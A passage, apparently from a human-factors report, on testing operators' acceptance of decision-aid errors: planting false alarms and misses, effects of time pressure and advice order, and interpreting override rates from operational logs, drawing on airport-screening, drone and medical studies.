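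In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted threats into 2.9 percent of bags, and the average screener saw 345 of them in six months. About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 events per screener, depending on the half-year.

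These figures imply a correlation of about 0.023 between two answers from the same screener. With that correlation, the 200 observations in the earlier example would count as about 166 independent ones instead of 71. But these screeners worked without automated explosive detection, so the data don't show how much people differ in their readiness to follow an aid. That readiness may vary much more, given how widely the students in Skitka's experiment differed. The experimenter should estimate the correlation in a pilot with the aid switched on.

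A projected threat would become an aid error only if the system also withheld the aid's alarm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar test for software, in which companies would plant flaws and count those that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss.

Planted cases have to look real. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. They also compared screeners' scores on projected threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to pass the covert tests, so the scores reflect real detection ability to some extent. However, screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the projected threats. An agency should therefore use projected threats to compare people or periods,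 and treat the detection rate itself as an overestimate.

The image library also becomes less useful over time. Over the four years, the average hit rate rose past 90 percent, and the number of events needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images.

Planting errors on a live air-defence console would be far more dangerous than planting them at an airport. The system would have to withdraw a false "hostile" label before anyone could fire, and a planted track could distract the crew from a real one. It would be better to plant errors during exercises with the weapons disconnected.

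### False alarms and misses

False alarms and misses affect operators differently. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for ground targets and watch gauges for system failures. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert when a gauge showed a failure. Over ten real failures, the false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

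| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time to failures, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
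| Ground targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

False alarms reduced compliance. Pilots who had heard false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, almost as long as unaided pilots took to notice a failure. Misses reduced reliance instead. Pilots with the miss-prone aid checked the gauges immediately when it sounded, but they spent more time watching them than unaided pilots did while it was silent. They also seemed to find fewer ground targets, although the differences between the groups on that task were only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

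Four errors per pilot is very few, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, planted 32 errors in 80 trials. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick and monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The aid made only false alarms for one group and only misses for another. Participants accepted 35 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the misses.

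Misses again reduced reliance but not compliance, since participants with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms as fast as those with a perfect aid. False alarms reduced both. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target less accurately even while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, and that false alarms do more harm overall than misses.

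However, nobody would deploy either of those aids. One gave 72 alarms, 32 of them false, and the other missed 32 of 40 failures. Participants had no reason to assume all was well when the second aid stayed silent, which probably explains why they accepted so few of its misses. Participants also knew which kind of error to expect, and those with the miss-prone aid could safely obey every alarm.

The difference may disappear with better aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested whether people tend to agree with an aid that shares their bias. For example, someone who readily answers "threat" might agree more often with an aid that gives many false alarms. Participants screened simulated baggage alone or with an aid prone to one kind of error. A points system encouraged a bias toward answering "threat", a bias against it, or no bias.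 The aid was 95 percent reliable, according to Bartlett's thesis.

Matching the aid's bias to the participant's made no apparent difference. Participants reported threats faster with the miss-prone aid whatever their own bias, but the accuracy and response time results did not show that false alarms were generally more harmful than misses. A 95 percent reliable aid makes few errors, so the study could have failed to detect a modest difference. Still, the drone results are a poor guide to how operators will treat an accurate aid.

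It is safest to plant false alarms and misses in the proportions the real aid produces, and to report the accepted errors of each type separately. If a session contains only false alarms, for example, operators can learn that the aid's negative labels are always right.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, a 2015 experiment, participants used an aid that was correct for several trials and then either gave a wrong diagnosis or became unavailable. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did, so switching the aid off can't substitute for planting a wrong label.

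An aid can also give the right label for the wrong reason. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners with an aid that marked possible explosives. Sometimes the aid marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. The screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when the aid made such errors. An experimenter who recorded only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" would have scored the aid as correct on those bags.

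### Obvious and subtle errors

Reversing the label on randomly chosen cases is the easiest way to plant errors, but it produces many that the real aid would never make. Real aids tend to fail on ambiguous cases, which people also find difficult. Random reversals would therefore overstate how well operators catch errors.

The difficulty of the cases can matter more than anything else in the design. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, the odds of finding an item at the highest difficulty level were about an eighth of those at the lowest. An experimenter who was free to choose easier or harder cases could therefore produce almost any rate of accepted errors.

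The aid's own test records are the best source of errors because they preserve the real mix of easy and hard ones. If the records contain too few, the experimenter can construct similar cases and have unaided operators judge them to check that they are as difficult as the recorded ones. A few obvious errors, counted separately, are also worth adding to find out whether operators have stopped looking.

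### The first failure of a trusted aid

Operators may use an aid for months before they see it fail, and a trial with dozens of errors can't reproduce that. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied the first failure. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. This was the first error for half the students, while the others had already seen one at the start.

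Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier error accepted the wrong diagnosis (about 20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5 percent). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Among students who worked through the longer session, those who had seen the early error still looked at more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, even after their trust had partly recovered (97.4 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the others).

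Of the 11 students who accepted the final error, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Logs of where operators click or look can therefore overstate how well they check.

Each operator can experience the aid's first failure only once, so the sample size is the number of operators. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent of operators accept that failure, the agency must test 29 operators and find that none accept it. If the true rate is near 20 percent, estimating it to within ten points requires about 62 operators.

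An error in the practice block removes this opportunity. Huegli and colleagues gave screeners 66 practice images with feedback and an aid that erred as often as in the test, so the screeners began the test knowing what its errors looked like. That is reasonable if real operators get the same training. Otherwise, the experimenter should keep the practice block free of errors, place the first error late for at least some operators, and report it separately from later errors.

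### Rare targets

Low prevalence makes misses especially hard to study. If 3 percent of contacts are hostile and the aid misses 5 percent of those, it makes about one miss per 667 cases. Collecting 29 misses would take about 19,300 cases, or 54 hours at ten seconds each.

Planting more misses at the same prevalence distorts the aid's sensitivity. A session of 300 contacts would contain nine hostile ones, and an aid that missed five of them would miss more than half of what it is mainly meant to find. To plant more misses, the experimenter has to accept a longer trial, a less sensitive aid or a higher prevalence.

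Most experimenters choose a higher prevalence than operators see at work. This can understate how many targets operators miss, because people miss more when targets are rare. Huegli and colleagues put a prohibited item in 24 percent of their images, compared with 2 to 4 percent at work, a figure already raised by projected threats and covert tests. They expect misleading marks to do more harm at the lower prevalence.

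Higher prevalence also makes alarms more believable. In that experiment, 48 of the aid's 80 alarms correctly marked a bomb. If only 2 percent of bags contained a bomb and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 18 percent of its alarms would be correct. Screeners would probably treat those alarms very differently. In the 2020 experiment *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, airport screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets when only 30 percent of alarms were true.

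A trial at high prevalence is still useful for comparing two displays or two windows. Before anyone applies the acceptance rate to real work, a smaller group should repeat the task at the operational prevalence, with enough cases to show whether their cutoffs move.

### What to tell operators about accuracy

Experimenters have told participants very different things about the aid's reliability, giving them different reasons to check its classifications. Zhou gave the exact accuracy. Huegli and colleagues gave the hit and false-alarm rates and described the kinds of error, but not how often each kind occurred. Wickens and colleagues said only that the aid was "not perfectly reliable" and whether it was more prone to false alarms or misses.

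Trial participants should be told what real operators will be told, in the same words if possible. If the manual gives an accuracy of 95 percent but the aid is 80 percent accurate in the trial, participants who expect one error in the first 20 cases will see about four. The trial then partly measures how quickly they notice that the manual is wrong. Asking participants at the end how often they thought the aid had erred shows what error rate they believed, which may differ from both the stated and the true rate.

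Feedback after each case has a similar effect. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen green or red after every case, so participants learned about each error within seconds. Radar operators may never learn about an error at work, so their trial should also withhold this feedback.

### Design checklist

1. Write down the claim to be tested, such as "operators accept fewer than 10 percent of errors", and whether it concerns each operator, the average operator or the first failure.
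2. Calculate the number of errors from that claim, and fix the number of accepted errors that would still count as a pass.
3. Estimate the correlation within operators from a pilot, then enlarge the sample to allow for it.
4. Keep the aid's real error rate if time permits. Otherwise, run a comparison group at that rate.
5. Take errors from the aid's test records, in their real proportions of false alarms and misses.
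6. Have unaided operators judge the same cases, or equally difficult ones, in the same decision window.
7. Spread the errors across a large pool of cases and vary their order between operators.
8. Decide whether operators will meet an error in practice, and record the position of the first one in the test.
9. Set the prevalence, and calculate what share of each label will be correct at that prevalence and in real use.
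10. Match the instructions and feedback to those of the real job.
11. Fix the rules for excluding participants before the trial, and do not exclude anyone for doing worse than the aid.
12. For errors planted in live work, test that the system withdraws each one before it can cause harm, and replace cases that operators have begun to recognise.

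## What time limits do to acceptance

People's own judgments usually get worse when they have less time, so they disagree with an accurate aid more often and have more chances to switch to its answer, as in the invented 400-trial example. Since the late 2000s, researchers have also tested whether time pressure makes people more willing to switch once they disagree with the aid. Some experiments have found that it does. In others, the extra mistakes alone would explain roughly all of the extra switching.

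### Hurried operators and reliable aids

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked participants to detect targets in a simulated drone task with a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved the team's performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was poor.

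In another 2009 experiment, Rice and Keller found that participants with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, so the human-aid team did worse than the aid would have done alone. Participants under time pressure tended to comply with the aid, and the team did as well as the aid or better. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes these results and a follow-up that also varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure was less beneficial when the targets were easy to find.

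The same change in behaviour can produce all these results. Let p be the operator's unaided accuracy, a the aid's accuracy and y the share of disagreements in which the operator yields. If there are two classes and the operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's, then

team accuracy = pa + (1 − p)ay + p(1 − a)(1 − y).

The first term covers cases that both get right, the second covers mistakes that the operator corrects by yielding, and the third covers wrong labels that the operator resists. Suppose operators yield in 50 percent of disagreements when they have plenty of time and in 80 percent when hurried. The other figures in this table are also invented.

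| | Unaided accuracy, plenty of time | Unaided accuracy, hurried | Team accuracy, plenty of time | Team accuracy, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets, 95% accurate aid | 80% | 70% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Hard targets, 60% accurate aid | 80% | 70% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Easy targets, 95% accurate aid | 95% | 93% | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The formula can also be used to test whether people yield more under time pressure. If y stays the same, any loss of unaided accuracy lowers the team's accuracy by (1 − y) times that loss. In the first row, the team's accuracy would fall to 82.5 percent if operators still yielded half the time. A team that does better under time pressure, as in Rice and Keller's experiment, is therefore good evidence that people yielded more.

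This deference can outlast the time pressure. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students worked through two sessions with an aid that was 95 percent reliable. Students hurried in the first session did just as well in the second, whether or not they were hurried again. They had found that complying with the aid worked well, and they kept complying when they had more time to overrule it.

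Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might stop people from under-using highly reliable aids. That would be a poor reason to shorten a real decision window. An operator whose job is to catch the aid's errors needs time to judge each case, even if average accuracy rises without it.

### Advice before or after the first look

The psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey did not find the same improvement in two luggage-screening experiments published in 2020. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. They worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one.

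In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter time limit reduced performance with and without the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for participants who worked alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and participants working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

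Advice that arrives after the inspection doesn't reduce the time for it and can correct mistakes made in haste. But the second experiment does not show that hurried participants deferred more. If people yield in half of disagreements whether or not they are hurried, only half of any loss in their own accuracy carries over to their final answers, and an experiment can easily miss a loss of that size. By this reasoning, advice given before the inspection should also have reduced the loss, and it is not clear why it didn't. Perhaps participants spent part of their 4.5 seconds checking the label and had less time to search the rest of the bag.

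Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants recruited online played doctors who had to use a set of logical rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

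In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in alternate blocks. One timer recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider when the advice came after a first answer. The timers created pressure, but participants could take longer than the recommended times. In the table, "accepted errors" means the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

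| | Accepted errors, no timers | Accepted errors, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 51% | 56% | 48 | 39 |
| Advice after a first answer | 37% | 42% | 65 | 56 |
| Random mixture, including puzzles without advice | 59% | 65% | 61 | 44 |
| No advice | – | – | 63 | 41 |

Under time limits, accepted errors rose by five or six percentage points in every group that received advice. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) in the advice-first group, the one for which Swaroop and colleagues had predicted it. The design probably hid part of the effect. Participants who began without timers worked faster in their later block without timers than in their first, because they had got used to hurrying.

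Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. Among people with timers, those who saw the advice first accepted more errors and answered faster than those in the other conditions. This pattern did not appear among people without timers. This is the clearest evidence that the order of advice matters more when people are hurried, although the puzzles took far longer than a decision at a radar console.

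People also differed in how much they deferred to the AI. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of the session who would accept more of the AI's errors in the second half. In the second experiment's mixed condition, only the participants who accepted fewer errors were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without advice. A time limit may therefore affect operators differently, which an average would hide.

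Swaroop and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people answered once before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterward. Time pressure increased reliance in some conditions and decreased it in others, depending on the type of task and when in the decision the pressure began. The timing is likely to matter because a limit on the first answer produces more mistakes for the AI to correct, while a limit on the second leaves less time to reconsider, so people may keep the answer they have.

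### More switches without clearly more deference

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured switches directly. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, in blocks of 26, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The faces disappeared after 10, 5 or 2 seconds. Participants then answered, saw the label from a simulated face recognition system, and answered again without seeing the faces again. They were told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time, which meant two errors per block.

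| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct (calculated) | 67.6% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| Final answers correct | 79.8% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Trials on which the answer changed | 14.8% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Changes per initial mistake (calculated) | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Relative fall in accuracy on the aid's errors | 31.1% | 45.3% | 44.4% |

The calculated rows are rough. Hua and colleagues report the average of first and final accuracy for each window, so first accuracy is twice that average minus final accuracy. The fourth row is the changes divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. Because the aid was usually right, this is close to the rate at which people switched when they initially disagreed with it.

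Participants changed their answers significantly more often at 2 seconds than at 10, which Hua and colleagues describe as greater reliance, but the number of changes per initial mistake was nearly the same. They also point out that less accurate first answers gave participants more opportunities to switch. Final accuracy supports the same explanation. If participants switched in about half of disagreements at every time limit, a loss of 4.8 percentage points in first-answer accuracy would lower final accuracy by about 2.4 points, and it actually fell by 2.2.

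The results for trials where the aid was wrong are harder to interpret. Hua and colleagues expected wrong labels to lower accuracy more when people were hurried, but found no significant difference in this effect between the windows. However, accuracy on these trials, averaged over first and final answers, fell significantly as the window shortened. More of the aid's errors therefore probably remained in the final answers at 2 seconds, at least partly because participants made the same mistakes themselves.

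The last row of the table suggests that participants may also have deferred more readily to wrong labels. Hardly anyone changed an answer that the aid shared, so this row approximates the share of correct first answers that participants abandoned. It was 31 percent at 10 seconds and 44 percent at 2 seconds. The test for a difference used the fall in percentage points, which understates such a change because hurried participants had fewer correct answers to lose. However, each figure is based on only about a hundred correct first answers, so the increase could be due to chance. An experiment with more aid errors could show whether it was.

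Confidence helps explain why the overall switch rate was so stable. When the aid was right, participants changed 30 percent of the answers they had called guesses but only 6.7 percent of those they had called definite. When it was wrong, the figures were 33 and 6.7 percent. These rates include trials on which the participant and the aid already agreed. Participants evidently decided whether to defer to the aid by how sure they felt. Their confidence was fairly similar in all three windows, even though their accuracy was not, so they had little reason to feel they should defer more at 2 seconds.

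Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and later with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted a harmful reversal when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold, but the AI's estimate and the expert's aided estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 aided judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent each.

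Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure nevertheless made these errors more severe. The average distance from the true percentage was 27.8 points in reversals made under time pressure and 19.4 points in those made without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases that varied widely, so this is weak evidence.

The study's stronger result is that experts gave more weight to the AI's estimate under the countdown. On the measure built from absolute differences, that weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). In a regression, the coefficient on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the coefficient on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

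These figures could change even if the AI's influence did not increase, because people don't give exactly the same estimate twice. If the AI's estimate is exactly right and an expert who ignores it makes unrelated errors of similar size on the two occasions, the first measure will exceed 0.5 about two-thirds of the time.

The regression has a similar problem. The AI's estimate helps predict an expert's answer simply because both are estimates of the same quantity. When the expert's earlier estimate is less accurate, it predicts the later one less well, and the regression gives more weight to the AI's estimate. In the unaided round, the average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 points with it, which implies about 27 percent more variance.

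If the experts ignored the AI and all the errors were unrelated, the ratio of their own coefficient to the AI's would fall by the same factor, from 1.39 to 1.09. The actual ratio under the countdown was 1.04. This rough calculation shows that noisier judgments could account for most of the apparent increase in the AI's influence, but it does not show that the experts ignored the AI.

### Checking or copying

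An operator who yields to the aid may have looked at the evidence again and found the aid convincing, or may have copied the label without checking. One way to tell these apart is to record how much of the evidence operators look at.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested 45 novices. Participants briefly saw the whole X-ray image, then had to move a small viewing frame over it with the mouse so the computer could record how much they uncovered. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. In half of the trials, an aid that was 85 percent accurate gave its label before the search began.

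Searchers can stop once they find a weapon, but they must keep looking to establish that a bag is safe. Both the aid and the shorter time limit reduced this extra searching. Participants uncovered more of the image when there was no weapon than when there was one, by 22 percentage points without the aid and 18 with it. The difference was 22.7 points with 10 seconds and 16.8 with 5. If time pressure encouraged copying the aid, the aid should have reduced searching more in the 5-second group, but Rieger and colleagues found no such interaction.

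Their performance data did not show greater dependence on the aid either. Participants with 5 seconds were right on 83.7 percent of trials, compared with 90.4 percent for those with 10. The 5-second group also had lower sensitivity, at 1.96 compared with 2.81, and needed more evidence before reporting a threat. The timeout rule may explain part of this need for more evidence. Participants knew that the computer would count an unanswered trial as "no threat", and one person in the 5-second group never actively answered "no threat" correctly, but let the time run out instead.

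Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants were sensible not to depend much on this aid, since they were slightly more accurate without it. That is a good explanation for the 10-second group, whose sensitivity exceeded the aid's 2.59, but a less convincing one for the 5-second group, whose sensitivity was well below the aid's. The 5-second group had reason to give the label more weight than the 10-second group did, but there is no sign that they did. Rieger and colleagues could have missed a modest change, though, because they calculated one cutoff per condition instead of a separate one after each label.

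*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) describes two experiments in which participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, with or without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other. Here too, participants uncovered less of the image when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. Time pressure reduced their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the aid's advice without thoroughly checking it.

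This can only be part of the explanation. If participants had copied every label, the team would have performed as well as the aid, but it did worse at every level of time pressure. Participants must have overridden a good deal of correct advice, sometimes perhaps after a search too brief to justify it. Reduced searching also doesn't prove automation bias, because a long search gains less when an aid is highly reliable, and an operator may sensibly spend the time elsewhere.

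Another approach is to charge people for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants chose which of several uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an imperfect aid. They could verify the advice with a calculator but lost money each time they used it. When more money depended on the decision, they verified the advice more often and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, so they were not just copying it out of habit. Under a time limit, seconds spent verifying one label can't be spent on anything else, so the limit's effect on checking may also depend on what is at stake.

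The experiment also varied transparency, meaning how much information the display gave about the aid and its advice. Participants with the more transparent display verified the advice less often, but their decisions were no more accurate. They may have treated the extra information as a substitute for checking.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), tested whether transparency could make up for a shorter time limit. Participants again assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, and had 12 or 25 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit, perhaps because operators need time to read and use the extra information.

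According to Salatino and colleagues, Tatasciore and Loft's participants also detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds. They may have stopped checking, or they may have checked but run out of time before they found the problem. The first would require better incentives or training, and the second a longer window or evidence that operators can read faster.

### Using response times to separate the explanations

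Response times can provide further evidence. Evidence-accumulation models treat a decision as a race between the possible answers. Evidence for each answer builds up at its own rate, and the first answer to reach a threshold wins. In the version used by Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, the response time is

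t = (b − k)/v + t₀,

where b is the threshold, k is the amount of evidence at the start, v is the rate for the winning answer, and t₀ is the time needed to take in the display and press the key. The starting point and the rates vary from trial to trial, so the answer with the weaker evidence sometimes wins.

An aid's advice can affect the race in two ways. Excitation raises the rate for the answer the aid recommends, so the label itself counts as evidence. Inhibition lowers the rate for the other answer, so evidence against the label builds up more slowly.

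Suppose a hostile contact appears on the invented console and the aid labels it "not hostile". The threshold is 100 units, both answers start from zero, and t₀ is small enough to ignore. Without a label, evidence would build up at an average of 20 units per second for "hostile" and 15 for "not hostile". The table shows when each answer would reach the threshold at these rates.

| Effect of the wrong label | "Hostile" | "Not hostile" | Decision |
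|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 s | 6.7 s | Correct override at 5.0 s |
| Excitation of 6 units per second | 5.0 s | 4.8 s | Accepted error at 4.8 s |
| Inhibition of 6 units per second | 7.1 s | 6.7 s | Accepted error at 6.7 s |
| Inhibition of 3 units per second | 5.9 s | 6.7 s | Correct override at 5.9 s |

In the second and third rows, the operator accepts the same error but at different times. Excitation makes people agree with the aid faster, as one would expect if they were partly copying it. Inhibition makes them slower to disagree but no faster to agree. In the last row, the operator finds the right answer despite the label, but only after a 5.5-second window would have closed. The same operator would have finished in time without the aid.

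Researchers estimate the two effects by comparing the rates in aided trials with those in similar unaided ones. Strickland and colleagues applied the model to a simulated air traffic control task, in which people decided whether two aircraft would come too close to each other. Participants relied mostly on inhibition when the aid was no better than they were, and began to show excitation when it was more reliable.

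This pattern suggests how time pressure could produce real deference. If a shorter window makes operators less reliable than the aid, and they realise it, they should start to use the label as evidence in its own right. But Strickland and colleagues' finding comes from comparing aids of different ability. An experimenter would have to test the prediction by keeping the aid the same, varying the window and checking whether excitation increases.

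In the model, haste can also increase accepted errors in two ways without changing how people treat the aid. People who are told to hurry tend to lower their thresholds, so they decide on less evidence and chance plays a larger part. A cluttered display or a second task can reduce the difference between the rates for the right and wrong answers, which makes the evidence less useful. An experimenter who records response times in aided and unaided blocks, at every window length, can estimate these effects separately from the influence of the label. The face-matching data do not allow this, because participants had unlimited time to answer after the faces disappeared.

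### Why the experiments disagree

The aid's accuracy has the clearest effect, because it determines whether extra deference helps or harms the team. It may also affect how much people defer. The drone experiments, which found that deference helped, used highly reliable aids. The luggage search study found no increase in dependence on an aid that was slightly less accurate than people working alone (85 percent versus 88 percent).

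A large accuracy advantage is not enough to make hurried people rely on an aid. Hua and colleagues told participants that the aid was right 92.3 percent of the time. At 2 seconds, participants were right only about 63 percent of the time on their own, yet they deferred to the aid in only about half of disagreements. The students in the 2010 drone experiment had found out for themselves that complying improved their results. People may need such experience before they defer more. If so, trials without feedback would show less deference than trials with it.

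Task difficulty matters because time pressure can do little to worsen an easy judgment. The 2013 drone experiment used easy targets, and Hua and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces. Their results followed the same pattern, but none of the predicted effects was statistically significant, probably because participants were already so accurate without help.

The length of the time limit may also explain some of the disagreement. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Rice and others used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid. In Rieger and colleagues' own 10-second group, correct answers took 4.8 seconds on average, so their 5-second limit was demanding but still left time for some searching. With a much shorter limit, people may have only the label to base their answer on.

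Designs that give every participant both short and long windows may underestimate the effect, because habits carry over from one to the other. Swaroop and colleagues found a clearer difference when they put timed and untimed participants in separate groups. Carryover is not the whole explanation, since the luggage search study also used separate groups and found no greater dependence. Still, when an experimenter expects operators to learn a new way of using the aid under pressure, separate groups are safer than rotated blocks.

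The order of advice affects both what people do and what an experiment can measure. People who see the label first can copy it to save time, while those who answer first have their own judgment to defend. In the alien puzzles, people who answered first accepted fewer of the AI's errors. In the luggage experiments with 4.5 and 9 seconds, advice given after people answered also protected performance from time pressure. Earlier advice can sometimes do the same. In the medical search experiments, the aid reduced searching, so its advice must have arrived before the search ended, yet it also kept time pressure from hurting performance.

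On a console that shows the label with the contact, operators will probably accept more of the aid's errors in a shorter window if they tend to make the same mistakes as the aid. Whether they also become more deferential is harder to predict. Delaying the label until the operator has answered may reduce accepted errors, but it takes longer. Participants in the alien puzzles spent 17 more seconds per case when the advice came second, even with timers on the screen, and that exceeds the console's ten-second window.

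## Reading override rates from real operations

Once an aid is in service, an organisation usually has only the system's log. It can use the log to calculate an override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of classifications that operators could have overridden. Both numbers depend on choices the analyst must make and report.

### Cases, overrides and silence

Suppose the air-defence console's log for one month contains 500 "hostile" labels. Sixty are repeats, because the radar lost a contact and the aid labelled it again when it reappeared. The aid withdrew another 20 within a second, before anyone could respond. Of the remaining 420, the crew rejected 30, accepted 340 and left 50 unanswered.

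| Treatment | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Count every label in the log | 30/500 = 6.0% |
| Leave out repeats and withdrawn labels | 30/420 = 7.1% |
| Leave out unanswered labels too | 30/370 = 8.1% |
| Count unanswered labels as overrides | 80/420 = 19.0% |

If the system holds fire when nobody answers, the last figure is the share of labels that the system did not act on, which includes labels the crew never answered as well as those they rejected. The analyst should report unanswered labels separately, as with timeouts in a trial.

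Many logs record only alarms, so they can provide evidence about how operators respond to an alarm (compliance), but not about how they act when there is none (reliance). *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined a hospital whose prescribing software produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders in 2019 and 2020. Roughly nine orders in ten raised no alert. If any of those orders were dangerous, the software missed them, and an override rate would not include those errors.

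A log that keeps only the final click omits how long the operator took to decide and any earlier choices. An operator who studies the track for eight seconds before rejecting a label leaves the same entry as one who rejects it in half a second. The analyst also can't count how often operators switched their answers, including when they rejected a label and then changed back.

### Two crews with the same rate

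In a hypothetical case, an aid flags 1,000 contacts as hostile, and 50 of the flags are wrong. Two crews see all 1,000 flags, and each crew overrides 60 of them.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overridden (of 50) | 20 | 3 |
| Correct flags overridden (of 950) | 40 | 57 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Accepted errors per aid error | 60% | 94% |
| Overrides that hit a wrong flag | 33% | 5% |
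| d′ for telling wrong flags from correct ones | About 1.5 | 0 |
| Final decisions correct | 93.0% | 89.6% |

Crew B's overrides were no more accurate than random choices. Five percent of them were of wrong flags, the same as the share of wrong flags among all 1,000. Crew A is skilled at spotting wrong flags, but a supervisor who saw only the override rates would think the crews were equally good.

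Neither crew matches the 95 percent accuracy it would have achieved by accepting every flag. Crew A rejects 40 correct flags to catch 20 wrong ones, so its overrides are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong flag does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one. For crew B, it would have to do more than 19 times as much harm.

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If the aid got worse and 100 of its 1,000 flags were wrong, crew A's override rate would rise to about 7.8 percent even if the crew still caught the same share of errors and rejected the same share of correct flags.

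### Judging overrides afterwards

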